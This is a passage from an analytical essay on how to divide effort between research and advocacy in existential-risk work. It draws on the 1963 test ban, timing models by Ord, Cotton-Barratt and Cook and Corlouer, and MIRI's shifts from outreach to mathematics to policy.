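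Adler calls the group an epistemic community, a network of experts with recognised authority who share beliefs about causes and a policy project. He argues that theory strongly influenced leaders because there had been no nuclear war to learn from. The group consisted of several factions, which did not need to agree on everything but shared some common ground against their rivals.

Its ideas spread largely through people who moved between research and government. Jerome Wiesner had been staff director of a government study of defence against nuclear attack, and the study convinced him that no defence could protect Americans in a major nuclear war. He took up disarmament as a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. An enlarged edition sold 20,000 copies, a number Adler calls unprecedented for such a specialised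 work.

In the same year, Schelling and Morton Halperin tried out chapters of their book on arms control at a Harvard–MIT seminar. According to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, the participants included McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow and Henry Rowen, who soon took important posts under President Kennedy. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1970 that Rostow and Rowen had persuaded an American negotiator to propose a "hot line" between Washington and Moscow, which the Soviets accepted. If the newspaper was right, that idea reached a decision without a public campaign, because people who had discussed it with the theorists were now in office.

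Testing attracted much more public attention. Campaigners founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. The chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from more than 9,000 scientists and presented them to the United Nations in January 1958.

In St Louis, scientists and other residents did research through a movement. Fallout contains strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and builds up in children's bones and teeth. To measure this, researchers needed thousands of teeth from children whose birthplace and date of birth they knew. A citizens' group, the Committee for Nuclear Information, worked with local universities to start the Baby Tooth Survey in December 1958. Volunteers publicised it, and parents eventually posted about 300,000 teeth. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published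 its first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed rising levels of strontium-90 in children born in the early 1950s.

No laboratory could have bought such a sample, so the research depended on volunteers. Sending in a tooth also gave thousands of families a personal reason to follow the debate. The committee aimed to inform people without telling them which policy to support, which helped protect its credibility. But the survey measured exposure, and did not show how many children would fall ill or whether a test ban would make nuclear war less likely.

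Diplomacy moved more slowly than the campaign. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect tests, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November. Their negotiations stalled over underground explosions, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspectors on site. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In 1959 and 1962, Western governments offered a ban that left out underground tests, but the Soviet government refused both times.

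The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow agreed within two weeks on the kind of partial ban that the Soviets had earlier refused. Kennedy then encouraged Norman Cousins, an editor and co-founder of SANE, to organise public support for ratification, and the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19. In Kingdon's terms, fallout was the problem and a partial ban was the proposal already available, but the politics did not allow an agreement until after the crisis.

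### What caused the treaty

Historians disagree about how much the campaign mattered. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of the credit to the worldwide movement, which made it politically harder for governments to continue testing. *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation* instead stresses the role of scientists inside the American government. The Atomic Energy Commission measured fallout, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency led the talks in Geneva, and the President's scientific advisers explained the evidence to Kennedy and eased worries at home.

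Others explain the treaty through relations between states. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats it as part of a wider settlement in which West Germany would stay non-nuclear. Some historians emphasise Kennedy's wish to hinder China's nuclear programme. James Cameron, writing about arms control more generally, argues that the search for a stable balance of weapons does not fully explain the negotiations. American leaders also had to consider their promises to defend allies.

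The timing suggests that protest alone was not enough to produce the treaty. The campaign was already strong in 1958, when it may have helped produce a pause in testing, but the treaty came five years later. The treaty's content doesn't settle how much protest mattered, because a ban on tests above ground was both what people who feared fallout would want and the most that the two sides could monitor without inspectors. Plausibly, the campaign made a test ban an attractive way to improve relations and the missile crisis made leaders want to improve them, but one case can't show what would have happened if either had been absent.

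Adler's evidence also bears less directly on the test ban than on missile defence, because he traces the experts' influence on the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. He notes that the peace movement wanted a very different kind of peace from the one the arms controllers wanted, but that SANE sometimes helped the arms controllers. The movement also helped arms control gain support when scientists who preferred disarmament accepted arms control as a temporary measure.

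It is even harder to say how much the treaty reduced existential risk. It sharply cut fallout, but the United States later carried out more underground tests than all the tests it had conducted before the treaty. Public concern about nuclear weapons faded for more than a decade. The historian Benjamin Wilson argues that elite science advisers helped protect the military-industrial complex and hampered disarmament, according to Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). If he is right, the advisers were very good at getting their findings adopted but may have moved policy in the wrong direction.

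### A model with two inputs

In the test-ban case, research and public pressure each seem to have made the other more useful. A simple formula can represent this. Let *R* be the effort that goes to research and *M* the effort that goes to movement-building and advocacy, with a total of 1. Then

impact = *R*^*a* × *M*^(1−*a*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the result depends on research. If either input is zero, the impact is zero.

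The best division maximises the logarithm of the impact, *a* ln *R* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *R*). Its slope, *a*/*R* − (1 − *a*)/(1 − *R*), is zero when *R* = *a*, so the best share for research is *a*. If *a* is 0.5, half the effort should go to each side and the impact is 0.5. A split of 90 to 10 in either direction gives an impact of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, or 60 per cent of the maximum.

The value of one more advocate, measured in extra researchers, is

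(1 − *a*)*R* / (*aM*).

Suppose there are three researchers for every advocate, the ratio that Green-Lowe estimated for American AI governance. The answer then depends on *a*:

| *a* | One extra advocate is worth | Impact at three to one, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 extra researchers | 58% |
| 0.5 | 3 extra researchers | 87% |
| 0.75 | 1 extra researcher | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1/3 of an extra researcher | 93% |

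So the same ratio can mean too few advocates, too many, or the right number. At *a* = 0.5 the next person should clearly become an advocate, because another advocate would add three times as much as another researcher. Even so, the present division does not waste most of the effort. The field already achieves 87 per cent of what it could with the same number of people, and moving to an even split would raise its impact by only about 15 per cent.

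The formula assumes that each side becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. If the two inputs could fully replace each other, a better model would be

impact = *aR* + (1 − *a*)*M*.

At *a* = 0.5, an extra advocate is then worth as much as an extra researcher, whatever the ratio of advocates to researchers. At any other value, all the effort should go to the more productive side. This might describe two ways of persuading the same minister, such as a report and a meeting, when either would be enough.

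Most real cases probably lie between these two. In Brazil, research changed some policies without a public campaign, but only after a national association of municipalities had provided an audience for it. Where an organised industry opposes a measure, evidence is less likely to be enough without political support. None of the field studies measures *a*, and its value may change as researchers answer more of the open questions.

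The model also leaves out the chance that the measure is wrong. If the possible harm and benefit are equal in size, we can include this chance by multiplying the effect of a successful campaign by 2*p* − 1, where *p* is again the chance that the measure helps. This factor is 0.2 at 60 per cent confidence and 0.5 at 75 per cent. Research that lets a movement choose a measure at the higher confidence level instead of the lower therefore makes the same campaign two and a half times as valuable.

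## How the best division changes as questions are answered

The best division between research and movement-building changes over time. Each answer makes further study of the same question less useful and a campaign based on the answer more useful. A danger may also arrive before researchers have finished, so a division that suits a field with forty years to work may be wrong for one with five years.

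### Ord's order of work

Ord considered when each kind of work is worth most in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, his 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. He began with what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another danger was larger, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of specific work is therefore worth more the later it is done.

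Ord gave four reasons why some work should come early all the same:

- Course setting means checking whether the effort is going in the right direction. The earlier people correct a mistake, the less labour they waste.
- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or group can do, such as a degree, better management or political influence. An early gain lasts for more years. Ord thought it especially important to make a movement less likely to collapse.
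- Growth turns labour now into more labour later, through investment or recruitment.
- Serial depth matters when work has stages that people must finish in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

Course setting, which is basic research, and movement-building both come early in this order, and specialised research on a particular danger comes last. Ord thought it quite plausible that specialised research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. He gave no calculation for either figure. He also didn't rank course setting against growth, so his argument doesn't show whether the next early worker should be a strategist or a recruiter.

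He allowed some exceptions. A field may need some early research to help with recruitment, and some to find out whether a danger is credible and which parts of it matter. Growth can also be too fast if it adds noise, changes the movement's values or makes a collapse more likely.

The order depends on Ord's assumption that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended more work on direction, ability and growth "over the next decade", with more specific research in the decades after that. He expected the best career advice to change in the same way, from movement-building or course setting, to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. That first decade had ended by 2026, so on his schedule specialised work should already have been taking a larger share.

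When a curator of the Effective Altruism Forum featured the article again in 2026, they asked whether the movement had divided its resources correctly since 2014, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of its community. One reader replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times drawn people and money away from efforts that were growing well. Another thought it might have been worth investing in growth, as has the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose careers that do good. These are a few readers' impressions, and nobody can observe what a different division would have achieved.

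### The S-curve

Ord's schedule depends on the date, whereas Rozendal and colleagues based the division on how much is already known in a field. They expect the total value of research at each of their levels (values, strategy and tactics) to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again.

Research on strategic questions starts slowly for two reasons. People who are unsure of their values can't tell which questions matter to them, and only work on the rung above can fix that. The questions are also vague and tangled, so researchers must first separate them. In the middle phase, answers from the rung above rule out many irrelevant projects, and each successful study raises several new questions worth studying. Later, researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information that nobody has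 yet, or belong to the rung below. By then the rung below has got through its own slow start, and additional effort does more good there.

A logistic curve, the standard S-shape, shows how this affects the next unit of work. If *V* is the share of the total value that researchers have gained, a little more work adds an amount proportional to *V*(1 − *V*). That is 0.09 when *V* is 0.1, 0.25 when *V* is 0.5, and 0.09 again when *V* is 0.9. A question that researchers have barely begun and one that they have nearly exhausted therefore offer the same low immediate return, and a funder who looked only at this year's results would abandon both. But work on the new question is worth more than its immediate return, because it brings the steep part of the curve closer.

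So slow progress doesn't show which flat part of the curve a field is on. Max Daniel and Kristoffersson disagreed about how much strategy research could still find, in effect placing the field on different flat parts, and the model can't show which of them was right. Rozendal and colleagues also offered no data to show that earlier fields had followed such a curve.

Their rule for choosing where to work is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". The highest level matters because a change there can make work at every lower level useless. Sensitivity matters because a level whose conclusions have stopped changing needs few new people. In 2019 they thought the right level was strategy. People working on existential risk roughly agreed on their goal, and more moral philosophy seemed unlikely to change it much. But they didn't know how the risk was divided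 among its possible causes or how likely civilisation was to recover from a collapse.

Applying the rule requires judging which level is most sensitive, which is hard in a young field. Rozendal and colleagues quote Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who took a different view. He thought people were too uncertain about which core problems were precise enough to work on, and advised newcomers to get a feel for the research landscape instead of searching for the most important problem.

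Rozendal and colleagues gave other reasons for spreading effort over the rungs, besides keeping specialists in place and having people ready to act on a strategic answer. A tactical finding may be easy to make and useful under many strategies. Working on tactics can also clear up doubts about strategy, and later discoveries may raise new questions on higher rungs.

Daniel thought the influence of lower rungs on higher ones deserved much more weight, and was pessimistic about strategy research that wasn't informed by tactical and factual work. Kristoffersson agreed that useful strategy research needs some tactics and data, but thought a modest amount would support a lot of strategy research. Daniel's point is convincing where a strategy depends on details. For example, strategists might favour licensing dangerous experiments until someone drafts the licence and discovers that no agency could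 inspect the laboratories. A few policy researchers can therefore help answer a basic question long before anyone is ready to adopt their drafts.

Critics often complain that effective altruists spend too much time thinking and too little acting. Rozendal and colleagues replied that the movement seemed to be progressing at the right speed and would act more as it gained clarity. A group could give that answer indefinitely unless it decided in advance what would count as clarity.

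### Preparing for a date nobody knows

Climbing the S-curve takes time. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that the sooner people expect a catastrophe, the stronger the case for acting on their best guess, though they were reluctant to act as if it were near. Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do some specific work early. Only people working now can prepare for a danger that arrives in ten years, while many more will be able to prepare for one that arrives in fifty. If extra work has diminishing returns, one more worker therefore adds more by preparing for the earlier danger, because less total work will go into it.

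He compared two kinds of AI safety work. The first assumes that roughly human-level AI will come within 20 years (S, for soon), and the second that it will come 20 to 70 years from now (L, for later). Work for an early arrival mostly means looking for solutions directly, while a later arrival leaves time to recruit people and set a direction. Since nobody knew how hard either problem was, he assumed that each doubling of the total resources would add the same amount to the chance of success. The value of one more unit is then proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is everything people will spend on the problem before they need the solution. The value of soon work relative to later work is

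[*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*n*(S)/*n*(L)] × [*r*(L)/*r*(S)].

Here *p* is the probability of facing each problem, and *n* is how relevant present work will turn out to be, which accounts for nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the late case would receive ten times the resources. By these estimates, work for the early case was about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though that case was less likely.

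A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase in past work keeps the total 1 per cent higher permanently. In this model, the ratio of past work on the later problem to past work on the soon problem replaces the last two terms. Its median estimate is 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the soon problem. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

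The estimates are too scattered to support either figure. The first model gives 0.12 with every researcher's lowest answer and 153 with every highest answer. But the calculation does show that a low probability of early arrival isn't enough reason to ignore it. It also suggests that work for a late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts more people, and Cotton-Barratt thought people should design it to do that. He suspected that too few people prepared for early arrival, because someone who spends twenty years on it will probably look foolish afterwards.

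In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) advised people to plan for many possible dates for advanced AI instead of picking one. He argued that experts disagree too much for a narrow forecast to be reasonable, and that many of them have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of early dates, gave 2030 as his median for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but still gave about a 10 per cent chance to dates more than 25 years away. Ord's own median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80 per cent interval was 3 to 100 years away.

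Ord used this to assess slow projects. He reckoned that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and put the chance of such AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. The book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline. A five-year project is then the better choice if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as one that has its effect at once. A twelve-year project, which would end at his median date for the arrival of such AI, must do at least twice as much good. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the deadline.

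Ord's list of slow projects includes both movement-building and foundational research, so an early deadline mostly favours direct work over either of them. Direct work here includes advocacy for the best measure people already know. An early deadline doesn't clearly favour movement-building over research, or the reverse. A late deadline also changes the politics. By 2035 there may be different leaders, different leading companies and much stronger public feeling about AI, so Ord recommended less enthusiasm for plans tailored to the present and more care about claims that would discredit the people making them if nothing happened for years.

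He wanted governments and academics to do more to hedge against an early arrival. He suspected that people already working on AI risk were betting on it too heavily, though he wasn't sure how they divided their work. One commenter accepted the wide distribution but still thought most people should concentrate on early dates. Who is right depends both on how likely early and late dates are and on how much difference a person's work would make in each case.

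### The Cook and Corlouer model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, combined a deadline with separate stocks of research and influence. The deadline is the arrival of AGI, or artificial general intelligence. A single funder decides each year how much to spend on research (*x*) and on influence (*y*), and invests the rest. The research stock consists of knowledge about making AI safe and the people and systems needed to apply it. Influence is control over how AI develops, gained through personal contacts or policy, for example. With *K* for money, *R* for research and *I* for influence, and with Cook's main estimates filled in, the equations are

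d*K*/d*t* = *rK* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *c* *y*^0.2 *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*.

Money grows at a rate *r* that starts at 20 per cent a year and falls towards 8.5 per cent. The exponents on *x* and *y* create diminishing returns. Doubling spending on research speeds its growth by only 23 per cent, and doubling spending on influence speeds its growth by only 15 per cent. A funder who already has some influence can gain more of it more easily. The term *c* measures how much influence a given sum buys, and it falls as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. Cook put it at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and expected it to eventually fall to 0.02.

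The last terms in the second and third equations are losses. After ten years without new spending, about 74 per cent of the research would still be useful, but only 8 per cent of the influence would remain, because the developers that a funder can influence may no longer be the ones that matter. These losses are a reason to fund research early and influence late. Competition is a reason to fund influence early, since it could later cost 50 times as much as it did in 2015.

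Research and influence together determine how prepared people are when AGI arrives:

*S* = [*γR*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

The weight *γ* is the importance of research, and *ρ* is how easily one stock can replace the other. The two stocks add when *ρ* is 1 and multiply as *ρ* approaches 0, so both simple formulas for combining research with political effort are special cases. Cook chose 0.3 because he thought the problem was mainly technical, but that nobody could solve it in practice without influencing developers.

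The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness,

*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))),

where *l* and *S*₀ describe how hard the problem is. The funder maximises

∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−*δt*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *δ*, set at 2 per cent a year, allows for other catastrophes. Cook and Corlouer found these approximate best spending rates, as yearly shares of the funder's capital from 2022 to 2030. They give more than one figure for two of the hard cases.

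| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that actual spending was at most 3 per cent. Spending should be fastest if the problem is hard and AGI is near. If the problem is hard but AGI is far off, the funder should save instead, probably because there is then time to build up enough money to reach the steep part of the success curve.

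In every case, roughly half the spending goes to research and half to influence. This even split depends heavily on the assumptions. If research could fully replace influence, nearly all the money would go to research, which is cheaper in the model. If research could barely replace influence, the funder would have to spend quickly on influence, because the existing stock of influence is much smaller than the stock of research.

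The exact rates are unreliable for several reasons. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer than that. When he varied nearly all of them at random, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year, though that was still above the actual rate. The inputs also included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, more than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook attributed to effective altruists. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed the following month, and in the model a funder with less money spends more slowly. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it left out research by other people.

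The model has two further limits. In the model, the funder's influence can't delay AGI, which is one of the main things advocates might want to achieve, so influence probably looks less valuable than it is. More influence also always makes success more likely, which rules out the possibility that the funder pushes for a harmful policy. This makes influence look more valuable than it is while people still don't know which policies help.

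In an alternative version of the model, the funder has a growing stock of things such as skills, people and trust, and can use it up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. If the median date for AGI's arrival is 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first use at most about 3 per cent of the stock each year, which resembles Ord's order. The funder makes the greatest effort only after the most likely arrival date has passed. A reader discussing *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. The late peak in effort follows from the assumption that the stock keeps growing faster than the probability of AGI declines, so a movement that expects to grow more slowly has less reason to wait.

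Knowing when AGI will arrive would help a lot. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated that a funder who was nearly certain of a medium wait, and then learned that AGI would come soon, would do 40 per cent better by changing the spending plan. In the reverse case, the gain would be 20 per cent. Ord thought the uncertainty was very unlikely to clear up before AGI arrives, which weakens the case for basic research on the date despite these potential gains.

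### A field in three stages

An invented example shows how the division might change. A new laboratory technique makes it cheap to alter viruses, and some biologists fear it could cause a pandemic. The proposed measure is to license the laboratories that use it. As before, licensing is worth 10 if it helps and −10 if it harms. The numbers of workers are only illustrative.

| | Stage 1: unclear questions | Stage 2: clear questions | Stage 3: agreed measure |
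|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that licensing helps | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Value of campaigning for it now | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Most that further research could add | 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Basic research | 12 people (60%) | 40 people (40%) | 30 people (10%) |
| Policy research | 1 person (5%) | 20 people (20%) | 60 people (20%) |
| Movement-building | 6 people (30%) | 30 people (30%) | 60 people (20%) |
| Advocacy | 1 person (5%) | 10 people (10%) | 150 people (50%) |

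At first nobody knows whether accidents or deliberate attacks are the main danger, or whether licences would just move the work to countries with weaker rules. A campaign for licensing therefore has no expected value, and twelve of the twenty workers try to separate these questions. Six look for recruits, because training takes years. One sketches possible rules to find out which would be impossible to enforce, and another asks governments for research money, which is unlikely to do harm.

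In the second stage, researchers have shown that accidents are the main danger, but they don't yet know whether licences reduce them. Newcomers can now take on separate parts of that question, so the number of basic researchers more than triples, though their share falls. More people draft rules, because a chance to get them adopted could come before the answer is certain. The advocates ask for a register of laboratory accidents, which would also give the researchers data.

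By the third stage, trials in two countries have shown that licensing reduces accidents without driving the work abroad. More research can add little, but laboratories oppose licensing because of its cost, so half the workers now press for its adoption. The share in movement-building falls because a recruit who needs five years of training would arrive too late, although volunteers and donors can help at once. Thirty people stay in basic research in case the technique changes. If someone invents a cheap machine that works outside laboratories, licensing laboratories may no longer help, and the field partly returns to the second stage.

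The best division depends on how much time is available. If legislators announced during the second stage that they would hold a single vote next year, the field should campaign for licensing once the chance of missing the opportunity by waiting was above about 43 per cent, and move people from training and long studies into drafting and advocacy. If the field had forty years, it could put more than six of the first twenty people into recruitment, as long as the researchers had time to train the recruits.

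### Signs that a question has matured

None of these writers gives a checklist for deciding when a field has moved from one stage to the next. The following signs are a synthesis of their arguments:

- Experts agree on the sign of a measure. The experts should include people outside the movement, since those who doubt the measure may have left or never joined. They can still disagree about how much it would help.
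- New studies seldom reverse the ranking of the options. A field can check this by writing down its ranking before each large study. If each study had a 30 per cent chance of reversing the top choice, there would be only a 3 per cent chance of ten in a row leaving it in place. This counts only if the studies could really have changed the ranking.
- Someone has written text that a government could adopt. It names who must do what, who checks and what happens if they fail, and the people who would enforce it have found it workable. Agreement on a phrase such as "avoid an arms race" isn't enough.

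The signs are most useful in combination. If studies have stopped changing the ranking but experts still disagree about whether a policy would help or harm, the question may be intractable rather than answered. More of the same research would then add little, and the field would do better to try small reversible measures or look for a different kind of evidence. If experts agree but nobody has written the policy text, the next worker should be a policy researcher. If the text is ready but officials ignore it, the next worker should probably be an advocate.

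## Deciding when to switch, as seen in work on AI risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has spent most of its history on the danger from smarter-than-human AI. It has moved from outreach to research and back, and its leaders published their reasons each time. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of such AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, some concerned with existential risk and some with general reasoning skills. In 2013 it chose mathematical research over outreach. In 2023 it began to put communications and policy ahead of research, a change its leaders explained in early 2024.

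### From outreach to mathematics

Before 2013, MIRI did research, taught people to reason better and ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that brought its concerns to thousands of people. It then passed the teaching to a separate organisation and sold the conference to Singularity University. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for putting much less effort into outreach. Its leaders weren't sure more outreach would add much, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were doing more outreach, with a prestige MIRI couldn't match.

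Both reasons concern the value of additional effort. MIRI's leaders did not say that their outreach had failed or that public attention had stopped mattering. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, they provisionally decided on the cut in mid-2012, when Singularity University offered to buy the conference, and the decision also depended on the sale. They were still gathering data on what their outreach had achieved when they wrote the review, and said the results might overturn their conclusions.

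MIRI could have used the freed effort for several kinds of research. It had published clear explanations of existing ideas, and strategic research on how technologies might develop and which responses looked promising. It had also worked on "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that could improve itself while keeping humane values. In that work, it gave priority to problems that were already precise enough for mathematicians over philosophical problems that were too confusing for anyone to state precisely.

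MIRI's leaders thought good strategic research was very valuable but hard to buy. Few people could do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most existing analysis had never been written up clearly. Mathematics attracted outsiders more easily because mathematicians could take an interest in a problem without sharing MIRI's view of AI. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. A four-person workshop had produced a new probabilistic logic, and further workshops would cost about $5,000 each.

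Rozendal and colleagues' rule, to work at the highest level that new information can still change, would probably have favoured strategy. MIRI's leaders also considered what their money could buy. If a strategic answer is worth ten times as much as a mathematical one, but a dollar is twenty times less likely to produce it, the dollar does more good in mathematics. But the problems outsiders can pick up quickly may not be the ones that matter most. Four years later, Flynn wrote that AI policy had the same shortage of people who could untangle vague questions.

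MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) also relied on other groups, leaving most outreach to institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, and most strategic research to Oxford. An organisation can therefore put nearly all its effort into one kind of work without suggesting that the whole field should do the same. But outreach won't get done if every organisation assumes that another will do it.

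### The research that failed

In 2017, MIRI's researchers began a largely unpublished programme to look for foundations for advanced AI that would be easier to make safe than gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train current systems. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed. They gave up partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive.

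So the research ended without an answer that a campaign could use. A failed project is often only weak evidence that a problem can't be solved in time. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that the problem can be solved in time. If it can, each team still has an 80 per cent chance of failing, and if it can't, every team fails. After one failure, the chance that it can't be solved rises only to about 56 per cent, and after three independent failures to about 66 per cent. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from other groups, but those judgements came from the same few people and so were not independent evidence.

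### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its leaders' views. In 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out three objectives: to try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to continue some research. He expected policy and communications to take priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the reasons: its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone learning to make such AI safe in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

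The hope came from events in 2023. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and had started a wide public discussion. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide shutdown was *TIME* magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's leaders still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but they thought every other plan they knew of was even less likely to.

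Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers have a 5 per cent chance of solving the problem in 10 years and a 40 per cent chance in 40. A campaign with a 5 per cent chance of winning the extra 30 years then raises the chance of success by 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 percentage points. If the same effort spent on research would raise the chance from 5 to 6 per cent, the campaign is better. If the public is less receptive and the campaign has only a 1 per cent chance, it adds 0.35 points and research is better. The two are equal when the campaign's chance is about 3 per cent. So MIRI could reasonably have changed its mind because of the public's response alone.

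In this example, the campaign is useful only because researchers use the extra time, so research remained important after the turn to policy. Unanswered basic questions usually weaken the case for a measure, but MIRI's demand for a halt is an exception. The less anyone knows about making advanced AI safe, the stronger the case for not building it yet, provided that a halt would work and would not make matters worse. Campaigners therefore don't need to wait for the technical problem to be solved, but they do need to know whether governments could enforce a halt.

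Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI would contribute more through research in the medium to long term, especially research that could support regulation, such as how to write safety standards around measurable properties. She expected persuading scientific advisers and people inside the AI companies to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years.

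A commenter thought MIRI had given up on technical research too early, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter pointed to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Progress came suddenly after Einstein questioned the assumption behind the search. The commenter placed the field on the slow early part of the S-curve from the previous section, while MIRI's leaders thought the work would not finish in time. Historical examples like this show that breakthroughs can be fast, but not that one was likely within the time available. A fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers gave a median of 9 years until human-level general AI and a mean of 14.6.

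Another reader worried that MIRI could lose credibility if it told the public that making AI safe was extremely hard and researchers then made real or apparent progress. People might stop listening to its other warnings. Others replied that MIRI should say what its staff believed, and that the public should trust them less if they turned out to be wrong. That reply is honest, but it doesn't address the possible damage to other groups that the public may not distinguish from MIRI.

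MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Where political support for a halt was lacking, MIRI's leaders favoured building an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decided this was necessary. Governments could build one before they agreed on how dangerous AI was, although the power to stop AI development could also be abused.

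After the turn, MIRI's staff found that they needed a different kind of research, on policy. An organisation that starts to campaign soon has to say who would have to stop doing what, and how anyone would check that they had stopped. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes six papers from its Technical Governance Team for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The team had also compared four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI, and drafted a sample treaty for a worldwide halt.

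### Which goals would clearly help?

MIRI chose its main demand while most people in AI policy were more cautious. In 2021 Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI during its turn to mathematics, was leading Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI). He found it hard to know which "intermediate goals", as he called things like a new law or a better-informed regulator, would clearly improve the chance that powerful AI turned out well. He was even unsure whether it would be better to speed AI up or slow it down.

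This uncertainty affects a funder more than someone with a single plan. A funder might consider fifty goals, all plausible, and each with an argument that it would do harm. For example, a funder could pay to inform officials about AI. Those officials might regulate AI more wisely, or they might learn how powerful it could be and try to get it before their rivals. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without some idea of how governments behave once they take AI seriously.

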